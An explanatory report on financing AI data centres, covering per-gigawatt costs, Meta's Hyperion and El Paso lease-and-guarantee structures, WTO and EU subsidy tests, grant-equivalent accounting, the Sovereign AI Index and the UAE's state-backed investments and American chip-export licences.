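# Government financing of AI data centres and computing capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the EU, South Korea and the United States

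## What an AI data centre costs and how companies pay for it

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. The industry measures a site's size by the electricity it can draw. Tens of megawatts used to be enough for a data centre, according to *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, a survey by the law firm White & Case. The largest projects of 2026 are sized at a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Chips, servers, buildings and power together make up computing capacity, or compute for short.

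Public authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the European Union, South Korea and the United States help to pay for computing capacity in different ways. But the biggest builders are private companies, especially the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that build on the largest scale. The effect of public money depends on what a data centre costs and how these companies already pay for theirs.

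### The price of a gigawatt

In July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the asset manager BlackRock agreed to develop a one-gigawatt data centre campus in El Paso, Texas. They estimated that the buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections would cost about $14 billion, excluding chips. The campus is due to open in 2028, so the final cost may differ.

The only finer breakdown is an unsigned estimate, *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, which covers American sites in 2025 and 2026. Scaled to a gigawatt, it puts land and building at $2.5–4 billion, electrical equipment such as transformers and backup generators at $4–8 billion, and cooling at $1.5 billion or more. Its central total is $12.5 billion, close to the El Paso figure, but the full range is $8–20 billion, so the split is only a rough guide. Still, land and building are clearly a small part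 of the total, and the electrical and cooling equipment costs more.

Young Liu, the chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, including the chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Such a site would hold up to 3,557 racks of servers at roughly $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total. That leaves about $15 billion for everything else, which is close to the El Paso figure, though the two come from separate sources.

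Chips may be taking up an even larger share of the cost. In November 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of capacity using Nvidia's previous generation of chips cost $35 billion, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's figures per rack, $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, imply about $20 billion and $15 billion per gigawatt. On these numbers, the cost of physical infrastructure has hardly changed, while the cost of computing hardware has risen by more than half. Some of that rise may only reflect differences between estimators, since Nvidia's own figure in 2025 was already $50–60 billion.

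The parts also wear out at different speeds. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The concrete presumably lasts close to 40 years, and the electrical and cooling equipment closer to seven.

| Part | Estimate per gigawatt, 2025–26 | Useful life |
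|---|---|---|
| Land and building | $2.5–4 billion | Up to 40 years for buildings; land does not wear out |
| Electrical equipment | $4–8 billion | Within the 7–40 year range |
| Cooling | $1.5 billion upwards | Within the 7–40 year range |
| Chips and servers | About $32 billion | About 6 years |

Servers wear out sooner than the building, so their yearly cost is a larger share of their purchase price. The research group Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt site owned by an American hyperscaler. It defines yearly cost as the amount the owner must earn each year to recover an asset's purchase price, plus a return, before the asset wears out. That cost is 24% of the price for servers and 13% for the building. At the 2026 prices above, the servers would cost about $7.8 billion a year and the rest of the site about $1.8 billion.

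Epoch AI's own total, based on the cheaper previous generation of chips, is $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. That rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

Electricity is a smaller cost than public debate suggests. Epoch AI's assumptions about price and usage give an annual electricity bill of just under $600 million. Foxconn's figure is $1.3 billion, which is still a fraction of what the chips cost.

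### One deal, step by step

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets, as opposed to running costs such as wages and electricity. A company can fund it with cash from its existing business or raise money from outside lenders and investors. Lenders provide debt, and the borrower owes them fixed payments however the business performs. Investors who buy a share of the ownership provide equity. They want a higher return than lenders because they receive only what is left after lenders are paid, which may be nothing. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require before they will fund a project.

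Technology giants traditionally paid for data centres directly (Fortune, 2025), but Meta brought in outside investors for Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. On 21 October 2025, Meta announced that it had formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private lending (Meta, 2025). Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%, and each side committed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. Meta contributed the land and the half-finished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta roughly $3 billion in cash.

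The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and connections, but not chips. Bisnow, a property news outlet, puts the initial phase at two gigawatts. If the $27 billion pays for that phase, the price is $13.5 billion per gigawatt, again close to El Paso's. Filling those two gigawatts with Vera Rubin racks would cost about $65 billion more.

Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its share through Beignet Investor, a special-purpose company, meaning one that exists only to own and finance a single project. If the project fails, the lenders can claim what Beignet owns but have no general claim on Blue Owl or Meta. (Fortune described Beignet as the joint venture itself, but Meta's announcement places the debt on Blue Owl's side.) Early reports put the borrowing at $26 billion, and the final bond came to $27.3 billion, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in a capital-markets magazine.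 The announcement named the fund manager PIMCO as the lead buyer, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. Equity was about $2.5 billion, based on figures in invest24, an investor's published notes, so lenders supplied more than nine-tenths of the money.

That bond is larger than Blue Owl's 80% share of the building costs, which would be $21.6 billion. The difference probably covers interest in the years before rent payments begin.

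The rent comes from Meta, which will lease the whole campus. Meta is an anchor customer, meaning a large buyer that commits in advance to a share of a facility's output, in this case all of it. Lenders like anchor customers because a signed contract is easier to lend against than a forecast.

Meta initially committed to only four years, though, whereas leases to hyperscalers usually run for at least ten, according to Bisnow. Meta (2026) reported in its first-quarter accounts that the leases begin in 2029 and add up to about $12.3 billion over the initial four-year term. Meta has the option to renew them for up to 20 years in total.

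This is a poor bargain for the lenders. They lent $27.3 billion, to be repaid by 2049, but only $12.3 billion of rent was certain. Meta could leave in 2033, and the lenders would then have a claim on an enormous, ageing campus in rural Louisiana that perhaps half a dozen companies in the world could fill. Those companies might not want it, especially if Meta had left because demand for AI was lower than expected.

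To address this, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease during the first 16 years of operation, and certain other conditions hold, it pays the venture any shortfall between the property's value at that time and a set threshold. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total and fall over time. In a hypothetical case where Meta left when the threshold was $24 billion and the campus was worth $10 billion, it would owe $14 billion.

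With the guarantee, the lenders' main risk is that Meta becomes unable to pay, rather than that a data centre built for the AI of the late 2020s fails to find tenants in the 2030s and 2040s. Lenders know how to judge Meta's ability to pay, and Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among them. Meta also seems to have taken on the construction risk. *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23 that draws on documents from the rating agency S&P, says Meta must pay rent even if the buildings are late and must cover any costs above 105% of the budget.

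The bonds pay about 6.6% a year, according to AI CERTs, which is 2.25 percentage points more than the US government paid at the time, according to invest24's notes. S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta's own AA-. IFR's columnist argued that Meta paid more than it would have on ordinary bonds, and noted that their price rose about ten points when trading began, a sign that the first buyers had got them cheaply. On a debt of this size, each extra percentage point of interest costs $273 million a year.

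In return, Meta got the freedom to leave and kept the venture's debt off its balance sheet. It does not count the debt as its own because it says it does not control the decisions that matter most to the venture, such as finding new tenants or selling buildings. It has also recorded no liability for the guarantee, because it considers a payment improbable. Yet it reported a maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion on the venture as of 31 March 2026. Its auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but flagged it as an especially difficult judgement, and IFR's columnist reasonably asked how the debt could be off the balance sheet when Meta was so plainly at risk. A government, like Meta, can use a guarantee to raise tens of billions of dollars without paying anything up front.

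Meta used almost the same structure at El Paso nine months later, with $12.5 billion of debt and a guarantee that starts at about $13 billion. Lenders were less eager this time. They demanded an interest rate 2.875 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds, and their orders came to only 1.6 times the amount on offer, according to *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

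### From cash to borrowing

Hyperion is large, but it is a small piece of what the hyperscalers are building. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, by the count in Quartz. Their plans for 2026, as they stood at the end of October, come to $720–740 billion:

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
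| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

These are company forecasts. By the end of September the four had actually spent a little over $515 billion, according to Fitzgerald, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft had just cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The companies have given no totals for 2027, only phrases such as "meaningfully more", but Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

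Until recently the four companies could pay for all this out of their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash their operations bring in minus capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the first quarter of 2026 Meta's operations brought in $32 billion and it spent $19 billion on property and equipment. By the third quarter its free cash flow was negative, and so were Amazon's and Alphabet's. Alphabet had already reported its first cash burn on record in July, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026).

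Companies have borrowed to cover the gap. Amazon's long-term debt rose by 81% to $119 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's rose by 111% to $98 billion in the first half, according to an article on a Chinese technology site (李, 2026, *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*).

Even the debt figures leave out some of what companies have committed to pay. *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Meta can book its use of the El Paso campus as rent instead of capital spending because the borrowing is secured on the project. By March 2026 Meta had signed leases worth about $183 billion that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and similar facilities, so its capital expenditure alone understates what it has promised to pay.

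The hyperscalers can still raise this money because lenders trust them to repay it. A newer company, or a country without its own hyperscaler, has no company like Meta to sign the lease and back the project, but a government can take on that role. Whether its help counts as a subsidy depends on how much better its terms are than the market's. The UAE relies mainly on ownership, with state investment funds holding shares in the companies that build and run the data centres. Saudi Arabia backs a developer and seeks much of the capital from outside investors. The EU mainly buys computing time in advance, which makes the public sector an anchor customer. South Korea is setting up a joint company with private firms and buying chips with public money. The United States relies on tax relief, chiefly from the states, most of which exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and also provides federal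 loans.

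## What counts as public financing, and what counts as a subsidy

Public financing is any arrangement in which a government supports a project with money, property or a promise to pay. A subsidy is public support on better terms than the recipient could get in the market. The two overlap, but a state fund that buys shares at the same price as other investors finances the company without subsidising it.

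### The forms of support

A grant is money the recipient keeps. Loans and equity work as they do in private deals, with the government as lender or part-owner. With a guarantee, or backstop, the government promises to pay if a borrower or customer does not. As with Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, the government pays nothing at first and may never pay anything.

In an advance purchase, the government commits to buy computing time before a facility can deliver it, which makes the government an anchor customer. Tax relief lets a company keep money it would otherwise owe. Economists call the revenue a government gives up through a special tax rule a "tax expenditure". Support in kind is anything a government provides other than money, such as land, electricity or permits. Outsiders can use market prices to estimate what a discount on land or electricity is worth, but permits usually have no price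 to compare against.

Governments often combine these measures. A state fund might own shares in a developer that also leases public land and sells computing time to ministries. EU officials can treat measures closely linked in timing and purpose as one intervention.

### Two legal tests

All five jurisdictions belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the subsidy rules in the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, support has to meet three conditions before the main restrictions apply:

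- **Financial contribution.** A government or public body hands over money (a grant, loan or equity), takes on a possible liability (a guarantee), gives up tax revenue it was due, buys goods, or provides goods or services other than general infrastructure. Instructing a private company to do any of this also counts.
- **Benefit.** The recipient does better than it would have done in the market. For a loan, the benefit is the difference between what the company pays the government and what it would pay on a commercial loan it could actually get.
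- **Specificity.** The support goes to certain companies or industries and not to the whole economy. A scheme with objective criteria and automatic eligibility normally passes as general, but investigators can still find it specific if a few companies receive a disproportionate share.

The list of financial contributions includes purchases of goods but does not mention purchases of services. Chips are goods and computing time is a service, so on the plain wording, a government that buys chips makes a financial contribution, but one that rents the same chips by the hour may not.

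The agreement also does little to limit subsidies for data centres, because its remedies depend on harm to another country's trade in competing goods, and data centres mostly sell services. However, it bans subsidies that require the recipient to use domestic goods over imported ones, which would presumably rule out a grant reserved for data centres that use domestically made chips.

The EU has a stricter system for its own members. They must notify the European Commission of any planned subsidy, which EU law calls State aid, and wait for approval unless the aid falls into an exempt category. To decide whether a deal contains aid, officials ask whether a private investor, lender or buyer of similar size would have made the same deal under normal market conditions. The Commission explained this market economy operator test in a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016).

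A government's policy reasons for wanting computing capacity at home, such as national security, do not count in this comparison, because a private investor would not accept a lower return for their sake. A good outcome does not count either, because officials judge the deal on what the government knew when it agreed.

The best evidence that a government has invested on market terms is a private investor who puts in money at the same time and on the same terms. The private share has to be substantial. The Commission accepted one-third of the equity in an Amsterdam network company, but rejected 10% in a Greek bank. A competitive tender can also show this, but a single bid is normally not enough, which could be a problem for very large data centres that few companies can build. Without a private co-investor or a competitive tender, officials look at comparable private deals or check whether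 the expected return covers the cost of capital.

A government that lends at its own borrowing rate may lose nothing on paper, but the loan can still be a subsidy under both the WTO and EU tests. Governments usually borrow more cheaply than companies, and the WTO test compares the loan with what the borrower would have paid elsewhere. On the EU side, Lexxion's *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*, a commentary from a legal publisher, points out that a rational investor seeks the highest profit however cheaply it raised the money.

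The EU test does not bind the other four jurisdictions, but it is a useful yardstick for their deals too.

### Why a loan and a grant cannot be added together

Forms of support become comparable once each is converted into its grant equivalent, the cash gift that would be worth as much to the recipient. The legal version is in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), which measures the amount of aid as if the government had given it as a grant, before tax. (The Commission plans to bring a revised regulation into force on 1 January 2027.)

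Suppose a government lends a company $1 billion for ten years at 5% interest, with the whole sum due at the end, and a bank would have charged 7%. The company saves $20 million a year, or $200 million in total. Because most of that saving arrives years from now, it is worth only about $140 million today, which is the loan's grant equivalent. If the government also gave the company a $1 billion grant, it could announce $2 billion of support, but the combined grant equivalent would be about $1.14 billion. If the government charged 7% on the loan, the loan's grant equivalent would be zero, but the government could still announce $2 billion of support.

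| Form | Grant equivalent |
|---|---|
| Grant | The whole sum |
| Loan | Interest saved compared with a commercial loan |
| Guarantee | Interest saved because of the guarantee, minus any extra fee |
| Equity | Whatever the government pays above what a private investor would pay |
| Advance purchase | Whatever the government pays above the market price |
| Tax relief | The tax the company no longer owes |
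| Support in kind | The market value, minus what the company pays |

The method is hard to apply when no bank would lend at any interest rate, because there is no market rate to compare with. The grant equivalent could then approach the full value of the loan. A new developer with no anchor customer could realistically face this problem.

Grant equivalent also leaves out the government's risk. A $1 billion loan at the market rate contains no subsidy, but taxpayers could still lose the full $1 billion if the borrower fails. A fair description of a loan or guarantee therefore includes both the grant equivalent and the most the government could lose.

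### Five hard cases

**A sovereign wealth fund buys an American data-centre operator at the market price.** This is public financing, because a sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. It is not a subsidy under either test, because a private investor would have paid the same price. If the fund buys existing shares, the cash goes to the previous owners, and the operator may have no more money to build with than before.

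When a federal agency makes a cheap loan to a utility that serves data centres, the utility clearly receives a benefit, equal to the interest it saves, but it is less clear whether the data centres do. EU officials distinguish indirect advantages, which a government designs to reach identifiable companies, from the side effects of almost any aid. A loan to strengthen a regional grid would probably have only side effects for data centres. A loan for a power line to one campus looks much more like a subsidy to the campus's owner if the utility passes on the savings in the campus's electricity price.

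**A state pays the market price for computing time it may not need.** Under WTO rules this is probably not a subsidy, because the price is fair and computing time is a service. EU judges have been stricter. In Lexxion's *Transactions at Market Rates Can still Confer an Advantage*, the State aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides describes a case in which Spanish authorities needed about 26,000 ferry tickets for pensioners but bought more than 46,000. The court found that the ferry company had received an advantage even if the authorities paid the market price.

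In June 2023 the EU's General Court applied the same idea to a French public body that had bought advertising on Ryanair's website, supposedly to promote the Montpellier region. The court agreed with the Commission that the real purpose was to keep Ryanair flying there. The Commission had found no sign that the French body assessed the campaign's likely impact, before or after paying for it, and this counted against the body.

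Nicolaides objects that the buyer decides what it needs, so a court should first ask whether the purchase serves a legitimate public task, and only then what terms a private buyer with the same task would have accepted. He knew of only a handful of judgments on the point. A government that buys computing time would be in a much stronger position if it had first estimated demand from its universities and ministries.

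Money that EU institutions award directly, with no discretion for national authorities, is not State aid. The same purchase could therefore be subject to the State aid test if a member state pays for it but not if the EU does.

**A depreciation rule is open to every industry.** Depreciation rules set how quickly a company can deduct the cost of an asset from its taxable profit. Faster deductions reduce tax now and increase it later, which works like an interest-free loan. The EU generally does not treat such technical rules as aid, unless they favour particular assets or companies. Under WTO rules, a general scheme can count as specific if some companies receive disproportionately large amounts.

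A general rule that gives every company the same tax deduction per dollar invested is probably not a specific subsidy. Hyperscalers could gain enormously from it because their capital expenditure is so large, but it is hard to call their share disproportionate when other companies get the same rate. The rule may still cost the treasury more than many specific subsidies do.

**A government grants an export licence for chips.** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a data centre in the Gulf may need an American licence before it can buy them. The government transfers no money and gives up no tax by granting the licence, so it makes no financial contribution under WTO rules. Under EU law, a government can give up revenue by granting valuable rights at too low a price, but this does not cover ordinary regulation for which it would not normally charge. The licence is therefore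 neither a subsidy nor public financing. It may still be worth more to the buyer than any loan, because the data centre cannot earn revenue without chips.

### Announced, committed and spent

Money is announced when a government says it intends to provide it but can still back out without breaking a contract or changing a law. It is committed once a signed contract or an approved budget covers it, and spent once it has left the government's account.

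Under EU law, a firm promise to provide money later already counts as a transfer of public resources, and the date of the aid is the day the recipient gains a legal right to it. Similarly, under the Commission's regulation, work on a project starts when construction begins or when the company makes its first binding order for equipment, whichever comes first. Buying land and obtaining permits do not count as starting work, although developers often announce both.

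Some forms of support do not always go through all three stages. A government can commit to a $10 billion guarantee and never spend a dollar. Tax relief often has no committed sum, because its cost depends on how much companies build.

### What the Sovereign AI Index measures

The best-known international comparison of government spending on AI is the Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026 with data to June, counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it and openly links it to the country's strategic interests, and if it has material public investment in domestic computing capacity, models or data.

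The index lists 184 projects in 67 countries, and 41 of the projects were new in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers.

The money is far more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders together account for about 90%. Other countries' disclosed totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars each.

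But CNAS warns that these totals combine signalled intentions, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending. CNAS cannot separate these stages consistently because the government documents behind the index do not.

A ranking by disclosed investment gives a Spanish project that was still in development ($97 million) almost four times the weight of a French supercomputer extension that was already running ($26 million). A large South Korean model project adds nothing to the totals because its budget is undisclosed.

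Some budgets may also cover more than the listed project. The index gives $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, which has a little over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that a rack of 72 chips costs $5.9 million, including the physical infrastructure. At that price, the cloud's computing capacity would cost about $330 million. The other $3.2 billion presumably pays for software, services, a wider government programme or something else. For a South African project, by contrast, CNAS counted only a $4.2 million grant and explicitly excluded the $78 million partnership around it.

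A country's position in the ranking therefore depends partly on how early it announces plans and how broadly it defines them. The finding that the money is concentrated in a few countries is more reliable than their order. If three-quarters of the money disclosed by the UAE and Japan never arrived, and every other country delivered in full, the two would still account for about a third of the total, down from about two-thirds. But other countries could easily overtake one or both of them.

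The index is even less useful for measuring subsidies. It can include a computer that a government bought at the market price, which may involve no subsidy. It focuses on domestic investment, so it leaves out a sovereign fund's purchases abroad. CNAS describes the index's coverage as a share of world output outside the United States and China, so it is little help in ranking American tax relief. A ranking by grant equivalent would require the interest rate on every loan and the price in every purchase contract, and governments seldom publish either.

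## State ownership in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi has most of the oil, and its state funds and ruling family provide most of the money for the country's AI data centres, usually by buying shares. The state's money is often hard to tell apart from the family's.

### Who owns what

G42, an AI and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi, is the main builder of AI data centres in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centres, and says it has 73% of the UAE market.

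These companies have two state-backed investors. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion. MGX, a younger firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, invests in AI and related technology.

| Organisation | What it does | Known owners and backers |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Sovereign wealth fund | Abu Dhabi's government |
| G42 | AI and cloud computing | Sheikh Tahnoun (control), Mubadala, Microsoft, Silver Lake |
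| Khazna | Data centres | G42, and a fund run by MGX |
| MGX | AI investment | Mubadala and G42, plus outside investors in its fund |

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on the board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). The size of each investor's stake in G42 does not appear to be public.

It is unclear how much of G42 the state owns, because Mubadala's shares are public property but Sheikh Tahnoun's may be his own. Accounts of MGX also differ. Mubadala and G42 back it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. But *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee, describes MGX as the sheikh's own company. If that is right, some of what is called Emirati state investment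 comes from the sheikh's family, which will receive some of the profit.

The stakes also overlap. Mubadala backs MGX, MGX's fund has invested in Khazna, and Khazna belongs to G42, which Mubadala partly owns. Adding up these companies' announced investments therefore counts some of Mubadala's money more than once. Some share purchases pay for no construction. For example, when G42 bought 40% of Khazna from the telecoms group e& in 2025, the money went to e&.

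### Who pays for the buildings and who pays for the chips

In September 2025 Khazna also arranged a ten-year, $2.62 billion loan facility with Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank, according to EnterpriseAM's *Khazna Data Centers lines up USD 2.62 bn in debt* (2025). The banks have committed the money, but Khazna may not have drawn all of it. At the price per megawatt Meta and BlackRock gave for the El Paso data centre, the full loan would cover the buildings, power equipment and cooling for about 190 megawatts, but no chips. Khazna plans to spend it on sites in the emirates of Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman, and in other countries.

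Abu Dhabi's government has long been a major shareholder in both banks, so the state probably has a stake in both the lenders and the borrower. The banks' willingness to lend is therefore weak evidence that the loan is on market terms, though shared ownership does not make it a subsidy. The interest rate is not public. If the rate were one percentage point below what an independent bank would charge, Khazna would save up to $26 million a year, and the grant equivalent would be about $180 million.

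The largest project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that the UAE and the United States announced in May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump. G42 is developing Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion, including chips.

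G42 said in May 2025 that it would pay for the buildings and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). It is less clear who pays for the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns them and OpenAI uses them, but Oracle could also be the buyer.

Who buys the chips makes a large difference to how much Abu Dhabi has at stake. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts cost $7.6 billion. At El Paso's price, the buildings and their equipment would make up about $2.8 billion of that, leaving $4.8 billion for chips and servers. If G42 buys everything, it has $7.6 billion invested, mostly in equipment that wears out in about six years, and it depends on OpenAI's payments to recover the money. If Oracle buys the chips, G42 is a landlord with $2.8 billion invested in longer-lived assets. The price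 OpenAI pays is not public.

The plan is for American companies to bring most of the chips for the rest of the campus. A preliminary agreement in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with one-fifth going to G42, according to the Senate staff report. The rest would presumably go to American companies with data centres in the UAE. A G42 executive said the company was in "deep discussions" with other US hyperscalers about the remaining four gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. At El Paso's price, buildings for all five gigawatts would cost about $70 billion. The campus would cost about $235 billion with chips included, based on Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt. Abu Dhabi could perhaps afford the buildings by itself, but $235 billion is more than half of Mubadala's portfolio.

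The state could also give hidden support in kind by charging the campus less for electricity. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). But a cheap tariff would not change the economics much. At the electricity bill Epoch AI assumes for an American site, even a 50% discount would save less than $300 million a year per gigawatt, or under 4% of yearly costs.

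### The first 200 megawatts

In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. Kamel reported more than 5,000 workers on the site (*Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026 the date had moved to "before the end of this year" (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The third quarter passed without an opening, and in late October the first phase was still "expected" in 2026 (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

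*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. The project therefore missed its third-quarter date by at least two months, a small delay for a site of this size in a year of war. Khazna's smaller data centre in Ajman was more than a year late.

However, the completed buildings do not show that the site has working computing capacity. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the UAE had received its first batch of advanced Nvidia chips by May 2026, but does not state how many or where they went. Epoch AI's page lists the site as operational from 1 December, but that date is a projection, and the page's latest satellite image is from November 2025. It is therefore safest to treat the first phase as built, but not to assume that OpenAI is using it until there is evidence.

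In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the rest of the gigawatt in three years. Epoch AI's median estimate for completion is January 2028.

### How American licences shape the financing

G42 needs American permission to fill its buildings with chips, and without it much of the other money would be wasted.

In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. Al Mubarak said the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time.

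The 35,000 chips may not be enough for the 200-megawatt first phase. On Bernstein's 2025 figures, a rack of 72 chips takes up roughly 170 kilowatts of a site's capacity, so 35,000 chips would use only about 80 megawatts. Nvidia also sells the GB300 as a module with two processors, and if the licence counts modules rather than single chips, the total is about 160 megawatts. That would fit better with G42's statement in January that the first deliveries would bring the 200 megawatts online.

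In July 2026 the United States went further and moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries for export purposes. Under the new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three kinds of buyer in the UAE can import advanced chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and Amazon.
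- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, but only until 6 April 2027.

After that date, G42 and Core42 must apply for a new approval unless they have become American companies. This deadline does not apply to the American companies on the list.

This is a problem for G42's lenders. A ten-year loan made in 2025 runs until 2035, and a data centre will probably need to replace all its chips at least once in that time, but G42's right to buy them freely covers less than two years of the loan. A building with an American tenant does not depend on G42's permission, because the tenant can import the chips itself. TNW therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that no operator can finance several gigawatts if it has to keep renewing its access to chips. But the deadline does give G42 a reason to lease buildings to American companies instead of owning the computing capacity.

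The other option is to change who owns G42. In July 2026 the company was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Setting up a new company in the United States was another possibility. Bloomberg's sources said G42 had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

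A majority sale would be a strange result for a programme of state ownership. Abu Dhabi would be giving foreigners control of a national AI company it had spent years building, so that it could keep buying chips. The data centres would remain on its territory, and it would keep a large minority stake and could spend the sale proceeds on more construction.

### What the UAE promised in return

The UAE has also promised to invest in the United States in exchange for its access. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Brett McGurk, an adviser to Cisco and a former American official, has described the Gulf states as ready to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in the American build-out. If the UAE applied that formula to Stargate UAE, spending $30 billion on the project would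 require it to invest another $30 billion in the United States.

The UAE has made a much larger headline promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, across many industries, over ten years. Its trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule. The American export rule put existing Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Without a published starting point and a list of deals, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1.4 trillion is new.

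MGX makes many of the state's AI investments. It was among the first shareholders in Stargate, a venture OpenAI announced in January 2025. It also has a minority stake in Vantage Data Centers, an operator central to Stargate, according to The Information. It is set to become the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, one of the biggest American operators, which an investor group agreed in October 2025 to buy for $40 billion. MGX's share of that price is not public.

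MGX invests money from outside investors as well as from Abu Dhabi. On 1 July 2026 it announced it had raised $49 billion for its first fund from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*. It plans to spend up to $10 billion a year over the next few years, and about 70% of its capital is allocated to North America. Only part of the money will go to data centres, because the fund also owns shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

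| Item | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion | Announced; amount spent unclear |
| MGX's first fund | $49 billion | Raised by July 2026, partly spent |
| Purchase of Aligned by MGX and others | $40 billion | Agreed in October 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, one gigawatt | $30 billion | Announced; buildings for 200 megawatts complete by December 2026 |
| Khazna's loan facility | $2.62 billion | Committed in September 2025; amount drawn unclear |

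### Are these stakes subsidies?

MGX's American stakes look like ordinary investments. Private investors bought into Aligned alongside MGX, and outside investors put money into MGX's fund because they expected a profit. Both facts count in MGX's favour under the EU's private-investor test, as long as everyone invested on the same terms. The $40 billion for Aligned goes to its former owners, so the purchase does not by itself add computing capacity.

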